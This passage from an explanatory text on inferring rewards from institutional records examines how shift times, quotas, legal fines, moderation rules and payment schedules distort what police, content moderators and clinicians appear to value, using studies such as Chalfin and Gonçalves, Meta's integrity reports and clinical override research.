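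Officers made about 30% fewer arrests towards the end of a shift, even though a late arrest was worth an extra $180 on average, about two thirds of a day's pay. The late arrests were also more likely to lead to a conviction, which suggests that officers were letting weaker cases go.

Chalfin and Gonçalves tested other explanations on a sample of 2,430 officers and 68,569 arrests. Tiredness does not seem to be the cause, because arrests fell as the end of the shift approached even after they controlled for hours worked. Officers were also not just receiving fewer calls or passing arrests to colleagues, because the chance that an emergency call led to any arrest fell by about 20% too.

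Chalfin and Gonçalves estimated the officers' values in dollars from these patterns and from officers' behaviour on days when they had a second job to go to. Arresting a guilty person was worth roughly $4,000 to them, and correctly leaving an innocent person alone was worth several hundred. Suppose the second figure is $400 and nothing else matters. An officer should then make an arrest if the chance of guilt is at least 400 / 4,400, or 9%, which gives an implied cost ratio of 10. If the arrest makes him stay late, and that costs him $440 more than the overtime pays, his threshold rises to 19% and the ratio falls to 4.2. An analyst without the shift times would pool the two kinds of decision and mistake some of the officer's wish to go home for concern for innocent suspects.

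The estimates also suggest that officers who cared only about good arrests would look as if they were chasing overtime. In the model, officers who did not mind working late would make 70% more arrests, and would make more of them towards the end of the shift. They would have a reason to wait, because an early arrest takes an officer off the street for hours in which he might have made a better one.

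### Revenue and quotas

Money can influence the police through a town's budget as well as an officer's pay. In 2009, Michael Makowsky and Thomas Stratmann found that Massachusetts officers were more likely to fine drivers from out of town, and that a town's financial difficulties made fines more likely. An analyst who saw only the tickets might conclude that officers in financially troubled towns disliked speeding more. But in 2011 the same economists found that the extra tickets reduced accidents. As with malpractice law, removing the whole effect of financial pressure could therefore make the inferred reward worse. Chalfin and Gonçalves also cite research finding that drug arrests rose after states passed asset forfeiture laws, which can let police keep property they seize.

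A quota for stops or arrests distorts the inference in the opposite direction to a shortage of scan slots. Suppose an officer thinks a search is worthwhile only if the chance of contraband is at least 20%, and he meets ten drivers above that threshold in a month. If his sergeant expects fifteen searches, he will also search the next five most likely drivers, whose chances run from 19% down to 12%. An analyst who does not know about the quota will put the officer's threshold near 12% and his implied cost ratio at 7.3, when the true ratio is 4. The analyst can infer his real threshold only from months when he chooses to search more drivers than the quota requires. Several US states ban such quotas, so a department there that uses one has a reason to leave it out of its records.

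### Records from places police already watch

A police log covers only the people officers stopped, and it shows who carried contraband only among those they searched, so the problem of selective labels arises again. Meyer and Gonzalez (2024), in *Detecting Bias in Traffic Searches*, worked out what an analyst can still conclude. They assumed only that officers do no worse than chance at choosing whom to search, then tried every possible number of unsearched drivers with contraband.

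Their main example is Durham, North Carolina:

| | Black drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 180,851 | 97,415 |
| Searches | 15,382 | 3,522 |
| Searches that found contraband | 27% | 27% |
| Innocent drivers whom police searched | At least 6.3% | At most 3.6% |

The hit rates are almost identical, so Durham would pass the hit-rate test. But regardless of what the unsearched cars contained, police searched a larger share of innocent Black drivers than of innocent white drivers. Meyer and Gonzalez found the same in 19 of the 25 state and local departments they examined. They interpret the difference as a lower search threshold for Black drivers, but the evidence doesn't establish this, because a single threshold can also lead police to search more of a group's innocent members if more drivers in that group look suspicious. The result is stronger evidence of who bears the burden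 of needless searches, which a reward based on finds would leave out.

Missing outcomes become more serious when a program decides where police go next. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but 60% of patrols go to the first. If every patrol records the same number of crimes, 60% of recorded crimes will come from that district. A program that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will send 60% of them there again, and the new records will seem to confirm the choice. If the program moves another tenth of all patrols each year to the district with more recorded crime, the first district's share will rise to 70%, then 80%. IRL could start the same process without any crime figures, since a reward fitted to officers' movements would be higher for the first district simply because they went there more often.

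Police records depend heavily on local practice. In 2019, according to Abrams and Goonetilleke, police in Washington, DC recorded 312 pedestrian stops a day per million residents, while New York police recorded fewer than five. Across the 16 cities studied, stop rates had no clear relationship with crime rates. Under-recording explains little of the gap between Washington and New York, since an audit suggested that New York police failed to record only about 40% of their stops.

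The best-known evidence of feedback is a 2016 simulation in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a published crime-prediction algorithm to drug records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Los Angeles that found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests when an algorithm rather than human analysts chose patrol areas. Brantingham had co-founded the company behind the algorithm. The trial is also a weak test of feedback because the algorithm and the analysts both used police records, so both could have inherited the same pattern.

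Dividing finds by searches would remove the error in the two-district example, because both districts would have the same hit rate. It would not help with a district where police never search, because it has no hit rate. To learn about such places, a department would have to send some patrols there for reasons unrelated to its past records.

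## Content moderation: rules, speed and legal exposure

Content moderators, who decide which posts stay on an online platform, have less discretion than a police officer choosing whom to search. They apply written rules that their employer can change overnight, and they often have only seconds for each post. Software makes many of the decisions. A moderation log may therefore reflect rule-following and time pressure more than anyone's judgement of the posts.

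### One post from report to appeal

Suppose a user reports a post that compares refugees to vermin. The platform adds the post to a queue, and a *classifier*, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, may move it up or down. If the estimate is high or low enough, the platform removes or clears the post without human review. Otherwise a reviewer compares the post with the policy and removes it, restricts who can see it, or leaves it up. A user whose post is removed can usually appeal.

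| Step | What the platform can record | What the log still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Who or what flagged the post, and when | Harmful posts that nobody flagged |
| Queue | The classifier's score and the waiting time | Posts that reviewers never reached |
| Decision | The action, the rule cited, and whether software decided | Whether the reviewer agreed with the rule |
| Appeal | Whether the author appealed and whether the post came back | Mistakes that nobody appealed |

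A change at one step of moderation can alter the decisions recorded at another. At Facebook and Instagram, large language models remove some posts from the review queue when they are highly confident that the posts break no rules, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). Reviewers then see a higher proportion of harmful posts and take down a larger share of what they see. An analyst who had only the reviewers' decisions could wrongly conclude that the reviewers had become stricter.

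### One log, two policies

Suppose reviewers remove 90% of posts of a certain type before a rule change and 10% afterwards. A log with equal numbers of these posts from each period has a removal rate of 50%. Under the softmax rule with σ = 1, the platform then appears indifferent between removing such posts and keeping them. Separate analyses of the two periods imply that removal was worth ln 9 ≈ 2.2 more than keeping the post under the old rule and 2.2 less under the new one.

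The answer also depends on what share of the analyst's cases comes from each period. If three quarters of the cases predate the change, the pooled rate is 70% and the platform appears to have a mild preference of 0.85 for removal.

Splitting the log at the date of the rule change corrects the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whose values the inferred rewards reflect. The reviewers may have been trying to apply the current rule correctly both before and after the change. An analyst who included the rule in the state would then infer a constant reward for compliance, which would contain no information about how harmful the posts were. The policy itself is a better source for the platform's view of harm.

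In January 2025, Meta began to rely more on users' reports for less severe violations, raised the confidence its automated systems needed before removing a post, and sometimes required several reviews. Meta estimates that, excluding large spam attacks, one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It also estimates that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%. Removals also fell, and Facebook acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, the fewest since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*.

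Suppose a platform removes posts that its classifier rates at least 80% likely to break a rule, then raises the threshold to 95%. Under the inferred reward, missing a violation would go from a quarter as bad as a wrongful removal to a nineteenth as bad, even though the posts had not changed.

Neither ratio clearly reflects Meta's own view. Masnick's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid* quotes the company as saying it had built its complex moderation systems "partly in response to societal and political pressure". By Meta's own account, the old log reflects some of that pressure. The new log may too, since Meta announced the change two weeks before the inauguration of a US president who had accused platforms of censorship.

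Meta's measure of mistakes doesn't offer a fixed standard either. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), staff judge a sample of removed posts against the company's own policies. When a rule becomes more permissive, leaving up a post that used to break it no longer counts as a miss. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects on similar grounds to Meta's claim that harmful content hardly increased after January 2025. The labelling can also change while the rule stays the same. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an apparent rise in nudity and violent content largely to new training and procedures for reviewers, which affected how they labelled the samples.

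By mid-2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by this measure, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). These averages cover all removals, including posts that nobody would defend, so they do not show how sure Meta must be before it removes a doubtful post.

Developers who train software on old decisions have the same difficulty with changing rules. In *ARGUS*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem at the Chinese technology company Tencent, where reviewers had approved many advertisements that broke rules introduced later, such as one against tutoring adverts that play on parents' anxiety. In their system, one language model argues that an old advert breaks the new rule, another defends the advert, and a third decides on the label.

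*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes how Pinterest's experts relabel the same set of posts under a new policy, so any difference between the two sets of labels comes from the policy and not from a change in what users post. But *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) notes that relabelling a whole archive is often impractical. *CoPE* (2025) instead trains a small language model on contradictory policies, so that the model can be accurate only by following the policy it is given. Such a model should handle a rule change well, but this training does not teach it which rule is better.

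### Seconds per post

Reviewers commonly work to two targets, one for the number of posts they decide and one for how often an auditor agrees with them. Suppose a reviewer removes 90% of clear violations when she has a minute for each post, and 75% when she has ten seconds. At σ = 1, the inferred value she places on removing them falls from 2.2 to 1.1, so an analyst would conclude that she cares half as much. The accuracy target can also distort the log, because it gives her a reason to remove a post she thinks is harmless if she expects the auditor to disagree. Her decision then reflects her guess about the auditor.

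Evidence on the accuracy of whole moderation systems is better. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that moderates with a mix of software and human reviewers. The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of 1,000 posts it had marked as breaking its policy. They judged that 34.6% of the 1,000 unmarked posts most similar to these also broke the policy. An analyst who assumed that Bluesky had chosen to allow every unmarked post would interpret these misses as tolerance, when perhaps nobody had looked at them.

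A shortage of reviewers can make a platform appear indifferent to serious harm. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. Five months later, about 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Compared with neutral tweets, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear and adult content 17 points more likely, while the difference for hateful tweets was too small to distinguish from zero. Tweets with violent hate were no more likely to disappear than other hateful ones. If we assumed these outcomes were deliberate, we would conclude that Twitter objected to scams and adult content but hardly to violent hate.

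This is partly because a shortage of human reviewers matters more for hate speech. No classifier that Tonneau and colleagues tested could identify hate speech reliably, but the best ones ranked about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of tweets, where reviewers could have found them. In a simulation, the number of moderators Twitter reported would have prevented only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, on average across six languages.

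The shortage of reviewers resembles the shortage of scan slots, except that Twitter chose how many reviewers to employ. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that preventing 80% of exposure to German hate speech would have cost about $21 million a year. The reviewers couldn't change the staffing limit, so the company's budget is better evidence than their decisions of what its managers were willing to pay for.

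Appeals correct some mistakes, but they are a poor measure of how many there are. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them wrongly. If a fifth of the people whose posts were wrongly removed appeal and four fifths of those succeed, the platform restores 16 posts, and an analyst who counted only those would put the error rate at 1.6% instead of 10%. A restored post may not have been removed by mistake, since Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* also counts posts that the company restores because circumstances have changed. Appeals against removals also leave out harmful posts that the platform never removed, and the people who decide appeals apply the same policy as the first reviewer.

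### Fines for leaving posts up

A platform can be penalized for keeping a post after a complaint that it is illegal, but is seldom penalized for deleting a lawful one. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) made this imbalance explicit. Its penalties applied from January 2018 until the EU's Digital Services Act largely replaced it in 2024. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, platforms had 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal content and normally up to seven days to decide harder cases. Fines for failing to remove such content could reach €50 million.

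Suppose a platform loses as much from deleting a lawful post as from keeping an illegal one, so it removes any post that is more than 50% likely to be illegal. If the law adds an expected fine of four times that loss for each illegal post left up, the implied cost ratio rises from 1 to 5 and the removal threshold falls to 17%. The platform would then remove a post that is 80% likely to be lawful. It is harder to establish whether real platforms did this.

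The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden* reports the highest figures. It found that between 87.5% and 99.7% of deleted comments from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels in the three countries were legal, depending on the sample. The German shares were the highest, at 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. This is consistent with over-removal under the NetzDG, but the study has no data from before the law for comparison. Platforms and page owners also delete a lot of lawful spam and abuse under their own rules, so most deleted comments would probably be legal even without the NetzDG.

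Other evidence suggests that the law had little effect on removals. Google and Twitter rejected almost four fifths of NetzDG complaints, and the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that campaigns against extremist content, concluded that the law had not significantly changed their behaviour. According to the Berlin research institute HIIG, in the first reports under the law Twitter judged that only about 11% of the content users complained about required action. But a high rejection rate doesn't rule out over-removal. Many complaints may have been groundless, and Facebook preferred to remove posts under its own community standards, which kept those removals out of the NetzDG figures.

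*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) has the strongest design. It compares German tweets about refugees from users who had posted the most toxic tweets before the law took effect with those from other users. Toxicity, as scored by a Google program, fell by 19% in the first group relative to the second. The study found no sign that users turned away from controversial political issues, and attacks on refugees fell more in places where the far-right party AfD had more Facebook followers. As with malpractice law, some of the legal pressure may have served the public.

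Jiménez Durán and colleagues could see only the tweets that had not been removed, so their estimate combines removals with hateful tweets that users decided not to write. Removal rates don't include unwritten tweets, which may help explain why Tonneau and colleagues found no relation between a hateful tweet's language and its chance of removal in 2022 Twitter data, even though only German content fell under such a law. Their comparison between languages could also have missed a moderate difference.

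Platforms' removal rates also differed before the law existed. In tests that the German government commissioned in 2016 and 2017, investigators reported 200 pieces of content to each company. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%, according to the Counter Extremism Project. The same criminal code applied to all three, so no single company's log would have been a reliable guide to what German law required.

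### What platforms tell the European Union

Since September 2023, the Digital Services Act has required large platforms to send a *statement of reasons* to a public database each time they restrict a post or account in the EU. Smaller platforms joined later. The database now holds billions of entries, but it doesn't include the posts or any decisions to leave a post alone. An analyst can't infer a reward from it because the state and one of the actions are missing.

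Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, examined all 353 million entries that eight social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. Almost every platform attributed more than 99% of its decisions to breaches of its terms of service, while X, formerly Twitter, marked every one of its entries as illegal content. LinkedIn and Pinterest have since said that when a post breaks both the law and their own policy, they record it as a policy breach. A removal prompted by fear of a fine can therefore look the same in the database as one prompted by concern for users.

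Some of the entries on automation and speed are also hard to believe. TikTok reported that software alone detected and decided 92% of its cases, and that it acted on 89% of all cases on the day the user posted. X reported no automation, yet said it had always acted on the same day. Facebook and Instagram recorded no fully automated decisions, although they described more than 90% of removals as automatic in their own transparency reports. Pinterest was much slower than TikTok or X, taking more than 30 days in 71% of cases.

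New reporting rules in July 2025 were meant to make the figures comparable. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) checked 630 million entries from the following six months against the platforms' own reports. The table shows how many times each platform acted on its own initiative under its terms of service, a count that should be the same in both sources.

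| Platform | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |

Even a correct accuracy figure can mislead when almost all posts are harmless, because a system can be highly accurate and still miss nearly every violation. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, which taken literally means that it caught fewer than two in every thousand violations.

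Part of the problem is the form itself. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) finds that the form's categories overlap and match platforms' rules poorly, so staff may often have to choose between several plausible labels. A lack of change in the entries is therefore hard to interpret. In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) found no meaningful shift in 1.58 billion entries around the 2024 European elections, but they could not tell whether platforms had kept the same practices or changed them in ways the database did not show.

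### Learning a community's norms from its removals

*Behavioral Homophily in Social Media via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies IRL to Reddit, a site made up of thousands of separately moderated forums, but it studies the users, not the moderators. Most studies of moderators train programs to predict removals. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) trains a separate classifier on each forum's past deletions and extracts the expressions that make removal more likely, which can reveal criteria that the forum never wrote down. *MoMoE* (2025) trains on 70,000 comments from seven forums and tests the resulting model on 30 others. Its removal data date from 2016 and 2017, so the model may enforce norms that those forums have since abandoned.

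Much of what such programs learn may come from other programs. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) finds that bots wrote 86% of 11.8 million explanations that Reddit users received for removals. More than half of the bots' explanations concerned a problem with the user's account, and only 0.5% concerned harmful or illegal content, compared with about 4% to 7% of those from human moderators' accounts. An analyst who pooled them all would infer that Reddit's moderators care mostly about account requirements, but explanations about accounts are so common because bots can check accounts millions of times with almost no effort.

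Pooling forums creates the same problem as pooling policies. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that judge texts by written criteria with models trained directly on people's decisions, including Reddit removals. In fiction, humour and peer review, written criteria could account for only 61% to 85% of people's preferences. The rest may be shared taste that is hard to put into words, though the researchers do not claim to have proved this. In a log pooled from several forums, a similar gap could appear simply because each forum has its own rules.

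Language models can also learn a single community's meaningless habits along with its norms. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests them on an artificial community with one real norm and several meaningless habits, such as using an invented word. The better a model followed the norm, the more it copied the habits. Attending to which behaviour the community punished reduced the copying but didn't end it. A removal log records punishments, which makes it more useful than a record of ordinary posts, but a model that learns from it may still pick up the moderators' own meaningless habits.

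Past decisions can guide a language model about as well as written rules. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.5 either the full policy or examples of earlier decisions. On a scale where 1 means finding every violation with no false alarms, Gemini scored 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with the examples, while Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Only 27 of the posts broke the policy, so the scores are uncertain. They also measure agreement with the researchers' reading of Bluesky's rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) also works from precedent, but keeps the old cases in a library outside the model, so a platform can update them without retraining when its policy changes.

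Platforms have begun to use AI to measure the results of moderation as well as to carry it out. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes deploying more advanced AI to enforce its rules and using AI to help estimate how much violating content remains. If both systems fail to recognize the same violating posts, those posts will be neither removed nor counted as missed.

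## Separating institutional pressures from the purpose of the service

An emergency doctor who treats a missed embolism as 49 times as bad as a needless scan may be protecting herself as well as her patients. A hospital that wants a program to promote patients' health would have to remove the self-protection from the inferred reward. Researchers have several ways to attempt this, but all need data that ordinary decision records lack, and some can also remove concern for patients.

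### Doctors who overrule a program

An analyst can include the pressure in the model as a separate input, so that the reward may differ between regimes. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with *overrides*, the occasions when a clinician rejects or changes an AI system's recommendation. Clinicians override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study, and hospitals usually regard this as a failure. The paper treats each override as evidence of a preference, because the record shows both what the system recommended and what the clinician did.

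The main example is a 67-year-old patient with heart failure. Guidelines recommend an SGLT2 inhibitor, which lowers the risk of hospitalisation for heart failure by about 26%. The program advises a primary care clinician to prescribe it, but he refers the patient to a cardiologist. If insurers pay for each visit, the referral brings in fees and spares him a perceived legal risk. If they pay for results, the delay costs his organisation money. Another possible reason for the referral is that he has never started anyone on the drug.

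Singh and colleagues sort overrides into five types, each with its own lesson for the program:

| Type | Example | What the program should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient has admitted to skipping his medicines, which the chart does not show | The description of the patient's state |
| Judgement | An experienced doctor rejects the drug because the patient's potassium is too high | The reward |
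| Workflow | The clinician has no time to explain the drug at this visit | Nothing (it drops the case) |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The description of the setting |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started a patient on the drug | Its estimate of that clinician's capability |

Capability is a number between 0 and 1 for each clinician and area of medicine. Singh and colleagues suggest splitting it into two parts, though their formulas use the single number. One part is whether the clinician can carry out a treatment safely. The other is whether the clinician's usual practice aims at the best outcome for patients or at what makes sense when insurers pay for each visit. The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

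P(a′ over r | s, c, κ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(κ) × [R(s, a′, c) − R(s, r, c)])).

Here s is the patient's state, c is the payment contract and the organisation around it, and κ is the clinician's capability. This is the softmax rule for two options, with β in place of 1/σ. Singh and colleagues set β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ, so the choices of more capable clinicians are less random and follow the reward more closely.

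Neither the reward nor capability appears in the record, so the program alternates between estimating one and the other. It first holds the reward fixed and rates each clinician by how well that reward predicts their overrides. Then it holds the ratings fixed and updates the reward, giving more weight to clinicians with high ratings. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

### Sound advice that disappears

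The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call *suppression bias*. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the heart failure advice because they don't trust themselves to manage the drug. A program that counts every clinician equally will learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug, although the advice was right and the clinicians needed help to follow it.

Singh and colleagues describe their method as robust to this bias by construction, but its robustness depends on the values chosen for β₀ and β₁. Suppose the 35 all override and the other 15, who are more capable, all accept. β appears both in the choice formula and as the weight on each case, so a clinician's influence on the result grows with the square of β. If β is twice as high for the capable clinicians, the 15 count as 60 against 35 and the advice remains. If it is only 1.4 times as high, they count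 as 29 and the advice still disappears.

The alternation can also go wrong at the start, because the system weights all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks. A reward fitted to those weeks would favour referral and so predict the 35 well, and the program might then rate them as the capable ones. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity. They set the first ratings from credentials and experience, and they would reject a finished reward if the actions it preferred were associated with worse patient outcomes.

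They also list failures that their method does not prevent:

- Capable clinicians may share a bad habit, which the weighting then amplifies, much as pruning towards a consensus would.
- A clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without thinking looks as if she agrees with them.
- Once the program stops giving a piece of advice, nobody can accept or override it, so the program never collects the evidence that would bring it back.
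- Outcomes go missing when patients change insurer, get care elsewhere or decline in ways that no claim records.

The paper reports no test of the method. Singh and colleagues say validation is under way. They work at Altitude, the company whose clinical deployment led to the approach.

### A reward that depends on the contract

None of the five types is specific to liability. An experienced doctor who refers a patient to avoid a lawsuit has the same information as the program and could prescribe the drug safely. A classifier would probably label her override as judgement, which gets full weight in the reward.

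Context overrides are also hard to tell from institutional pressure. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes hypothetical doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the record omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer that B is better and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The paper's method finds the smallest patient-by-patient adjustment to the reward that would make the doctors' choices look close to ideal. The size of that adjustment indicates how much information the record may lack. But the record may also omit how crowded the ward was. If doctors discharge patients early on crowded nights, the method will detect missing information without showing whether it was clinical.

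Even if every override is sorted correctly, R(s, a, c) may favour referral under one contract c and the drug under another. Both rankings can accurately describe what clinicians pursue. Someone has to enter a value for c before the program can recommend anything, and the model does not rank the contracts.

Singh and colleagues choose payment for results, and their preferred example is ACCESS, a Medicare scheme that pays when a patient reaches a target, such as controlled blood pressure, within the year. They argue that a program can learn a reward aligned with patients' health only where the incentives are also aligned with it. That may well be true of the heart failure patient, but it is a claim about health policy that no set of overrides could establish. Paying for targets also creates its own pressures, since it pays nothing for a patient who improves greatly but just misses the target.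 In one of their own examples of failure, clinicians at an organisation paid for results have learned to refer too few patients to cardiologists.

Conditioning on the contract is useful because it stops an analyst from fitting one average reward to decisions made under two contracts, when that reward describes neither. This requires records from organisations that have different contracts but clinicians of overlapping capability. Within a single organisation the contract never changes, so its effect can't be estimated.

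### Subtracting the fear of a lawsuit

A hospital that wants a single reward for all regimes could instead estimate the pressure and remove it. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) provides a formal basis for this by splitting a person's reward into an intrinsic part that never changes and a task part that the analyst knows. If the analyst can choose the tasks, a few observations are enough to estimate the intrinsic part. For instance, an analyst could offer a doctor a known bonus for not scanning a certain kind of patient, then raise it if she scans and lower it if she doesn't. Each choice halves the range in which the value of the scan can lie, so seven choices can narrow a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

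When Amin and colleagues can't control the tasks, they can only limit how often a program will misjudge what the person wants. Liability is even harder to deal with because nobody knows its size in advance, and the analyst has to estimate it by comparing liability regimes.

For the patient with a 3% risk of embolism, the expected penalty for scanning is 0.97. At the earlier ratio of 49, which includes liability, the expected penalty for sending him home is 1.47, so the program orders the scan. At 24, the ratio without liability, that penalty falls to 0.72, and the program doesn't order the scan.

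The second decision is not obviously better. The embolism trial protocol described earlier set the medical threshold for starting tests at 1.8%, and this patient is above it. A doctor who can't be sued might leave him untested because other pressures discourage her from testing. Suppose that, considering only patients, a miss is 48 times as bad as a needless scan. Managers' complaints about the scanning budget double the weight she gives a needless scan, which halves her ratio to 24. Fear of a lawsuit then roughly doubles the weight she gives a miss, which raises the ratio to 49.

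In this case the liability and budget pressures nearly cancel, so the uncorrected record is close to the purpose of the service. Subtracting liability alone leaves nothing to offset the budget pressure. Economists call this the problem of the second best, in which removing one of several distortions can make the result worse.

Subtraction can therefore remove care that the law was right to compel. To remove only the excess, an analyst would need an independent estimate of how bad a missed embolism is for patients. An analyst who had that estimate would have little reason to infer the ratio from doctors' choices.

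### A payment that jumps on one day

The effect of pay is easier to subtract from an inferred reward than the effect of liability, because payment rates are public. Einav, Finkelstein and Mahoney (2018), in *Provider Incentives and Healthcare Costs*, studied long-term care hospitals, which treat patients recovering from a serious illness. From 2000 to 2002, Medicare paid these hospitals a fixed daily rate. From 2007 to 2012, it paid about $1,300 a day up to a threshold, about $13,500 more when a patient reached it, and nothing for later days.

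Hospitals discharged 9% of patients on the day of the jump, up from 2%. These patients were healthier than those who had left earlier. An analyst who had the medical files but not the payment schedule might conclude that hospitals saw a special benefit in staying until exactly that day.

Einav and colleagues fitted a dynamic discrete choice model in which a hospital decides each day whether to keep a patient. The hospital's reward has one part for net revenue and another for everything else, such as the patient's health. The model can separate the two because the payments are known and Medicare's payment schedule changed. It can also predict behaviour under schedules that Medicare has never tried, one of which would cut Medicare's spending by 4.5% and raise the hospitals' profits by 5.1%. The model doesn't account for hospitals closing or providing worse care, which Einav and colleagues caution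 might happen under schedules that cut profits sharply.

They found no compelling evidence that the shift in discharges affected deaths, even though 30% of these patients die within 90 days of admission. So removing the effect of the jump probably removes little that kept patients alive, though harm short of death could have gone unnoticed.

The part of the reward that remains after subtracting pay can include motives other than concern for patients. In *Optimal Contracting with Altruistic Agents*, Gaynor, Mehta and Richards-Shubik (2022) studied a drug that dialysis centres give for anaemia. The centres earned margins of around 30% on it, and high doses can cause heart problems and death. Medicare's payment rate changed every quarter, which let the researchers separate the profit motive from what they call altruism. They note that this altruism may include a wish to keep the patient as a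 customer or to avoid malpractice liability. A program built to maximise this altruism would ignore the profit on the drug but might still protect the centre from lawsuits.

### Checking the reward against what happened to patients

Researchers can use patient outcomes to test an inferred reward without knowing anyone's motives. If patients do better when doctors choose the actions that score highest under the reward, it is probably close to the purpose of the service. But doctors treat sicker patients differently, so differences in outcomes may reflect how sick the patients were rather than how they were treated.

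Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk patients, and a scan cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both groups.

| | Patients scanned | Deaths if scanned | Patients not scanned | Deaths if not scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 100 | 0.8% | 900 | 1% |
| High risk | 900 | 8% | 100 | 10% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 7.3% | 1,000 | 1.9% |

An analyst who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that scans nearly quadruple the death rate and reject a reward that favours scans. Comparing patients of equal risk solves this problem if the file records the risk, but not if the doctor judged it from the patient's face. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an equivalent example from driving. When the car in front slows down, it affects both what the driver does and the distance between the cars, so IRL can fail if the data omit the slowdown.

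Serious illness can distort an outcome check even when the file records it. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) trained programs to choose drugs for 44,894 stroke patients in South Korea. The reward was based mainly on each patient's disability three months later. In a standard evaluation, one program appeared to do better than the doctors by about 0.06 points on a seven-level disability scale. The gain was small but highly significant (p = 0.0002), and it passed a common check for hidden differences between patients.

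Disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on the stroke's initial severity. Rhee predicted disability from facts known before treatment, which explained 70% of the variation, and rewarded the program only for the part they didn't explain. The apparent gain fell to 1.5% of a point and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The common check had missed the problem because it tests for unrecorded influences, and severity was already part of the reward. Rhee estimates that the adjustment may also remove about a quarter of any real benefit, but adding that back would not restore the original result.

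These programs learned from outcomes rather than doctors' choices, but using three-month disability to judge an inferred reward raises the same difficulty. Singh and colleagues likewise consider their own outcome check sound only with proper causal inference methods.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a *sensitivity analysis* that can help when an analyst suspects hidden differences. It assumes a limit on how strongly unrecorded factors could link treatment and outcome, then gives a range for how good a policy might be. A narrow range is reassuring, but the analyst has to choose the limit because the data do not supply it. Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure, and a reward that looks excellent for survival may look poor for disability or time on a ventilator.

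### What doctors write down

Hospitals also keep descriptions of how each case went. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used these descriptions to learn a reward without assuming that doctors chose well. They had a language model read the discharge summaries that doctors wrote for 25,370 intensive care stays for sepsis in MIMIC. The model scored each course of illness from 1, for a sudden and possibly avoidable death, to 5, for a good recovery. It also rated how much information each summary contained about sepsis treatment.

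Tan and colleagues then fitted a reward to pairs of patients, so that the patient with the higher score usually had the higher total reward. Pairs counted for more when their scores differed widely and their summaries were informative. Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another (0.91 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement).

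| Correlation of the reward with | Reward from summaries | Reward from survival alone |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Days alive without organ support in the first week | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Recovery as judged by where the patient went next | 0.59 | 0.41 |

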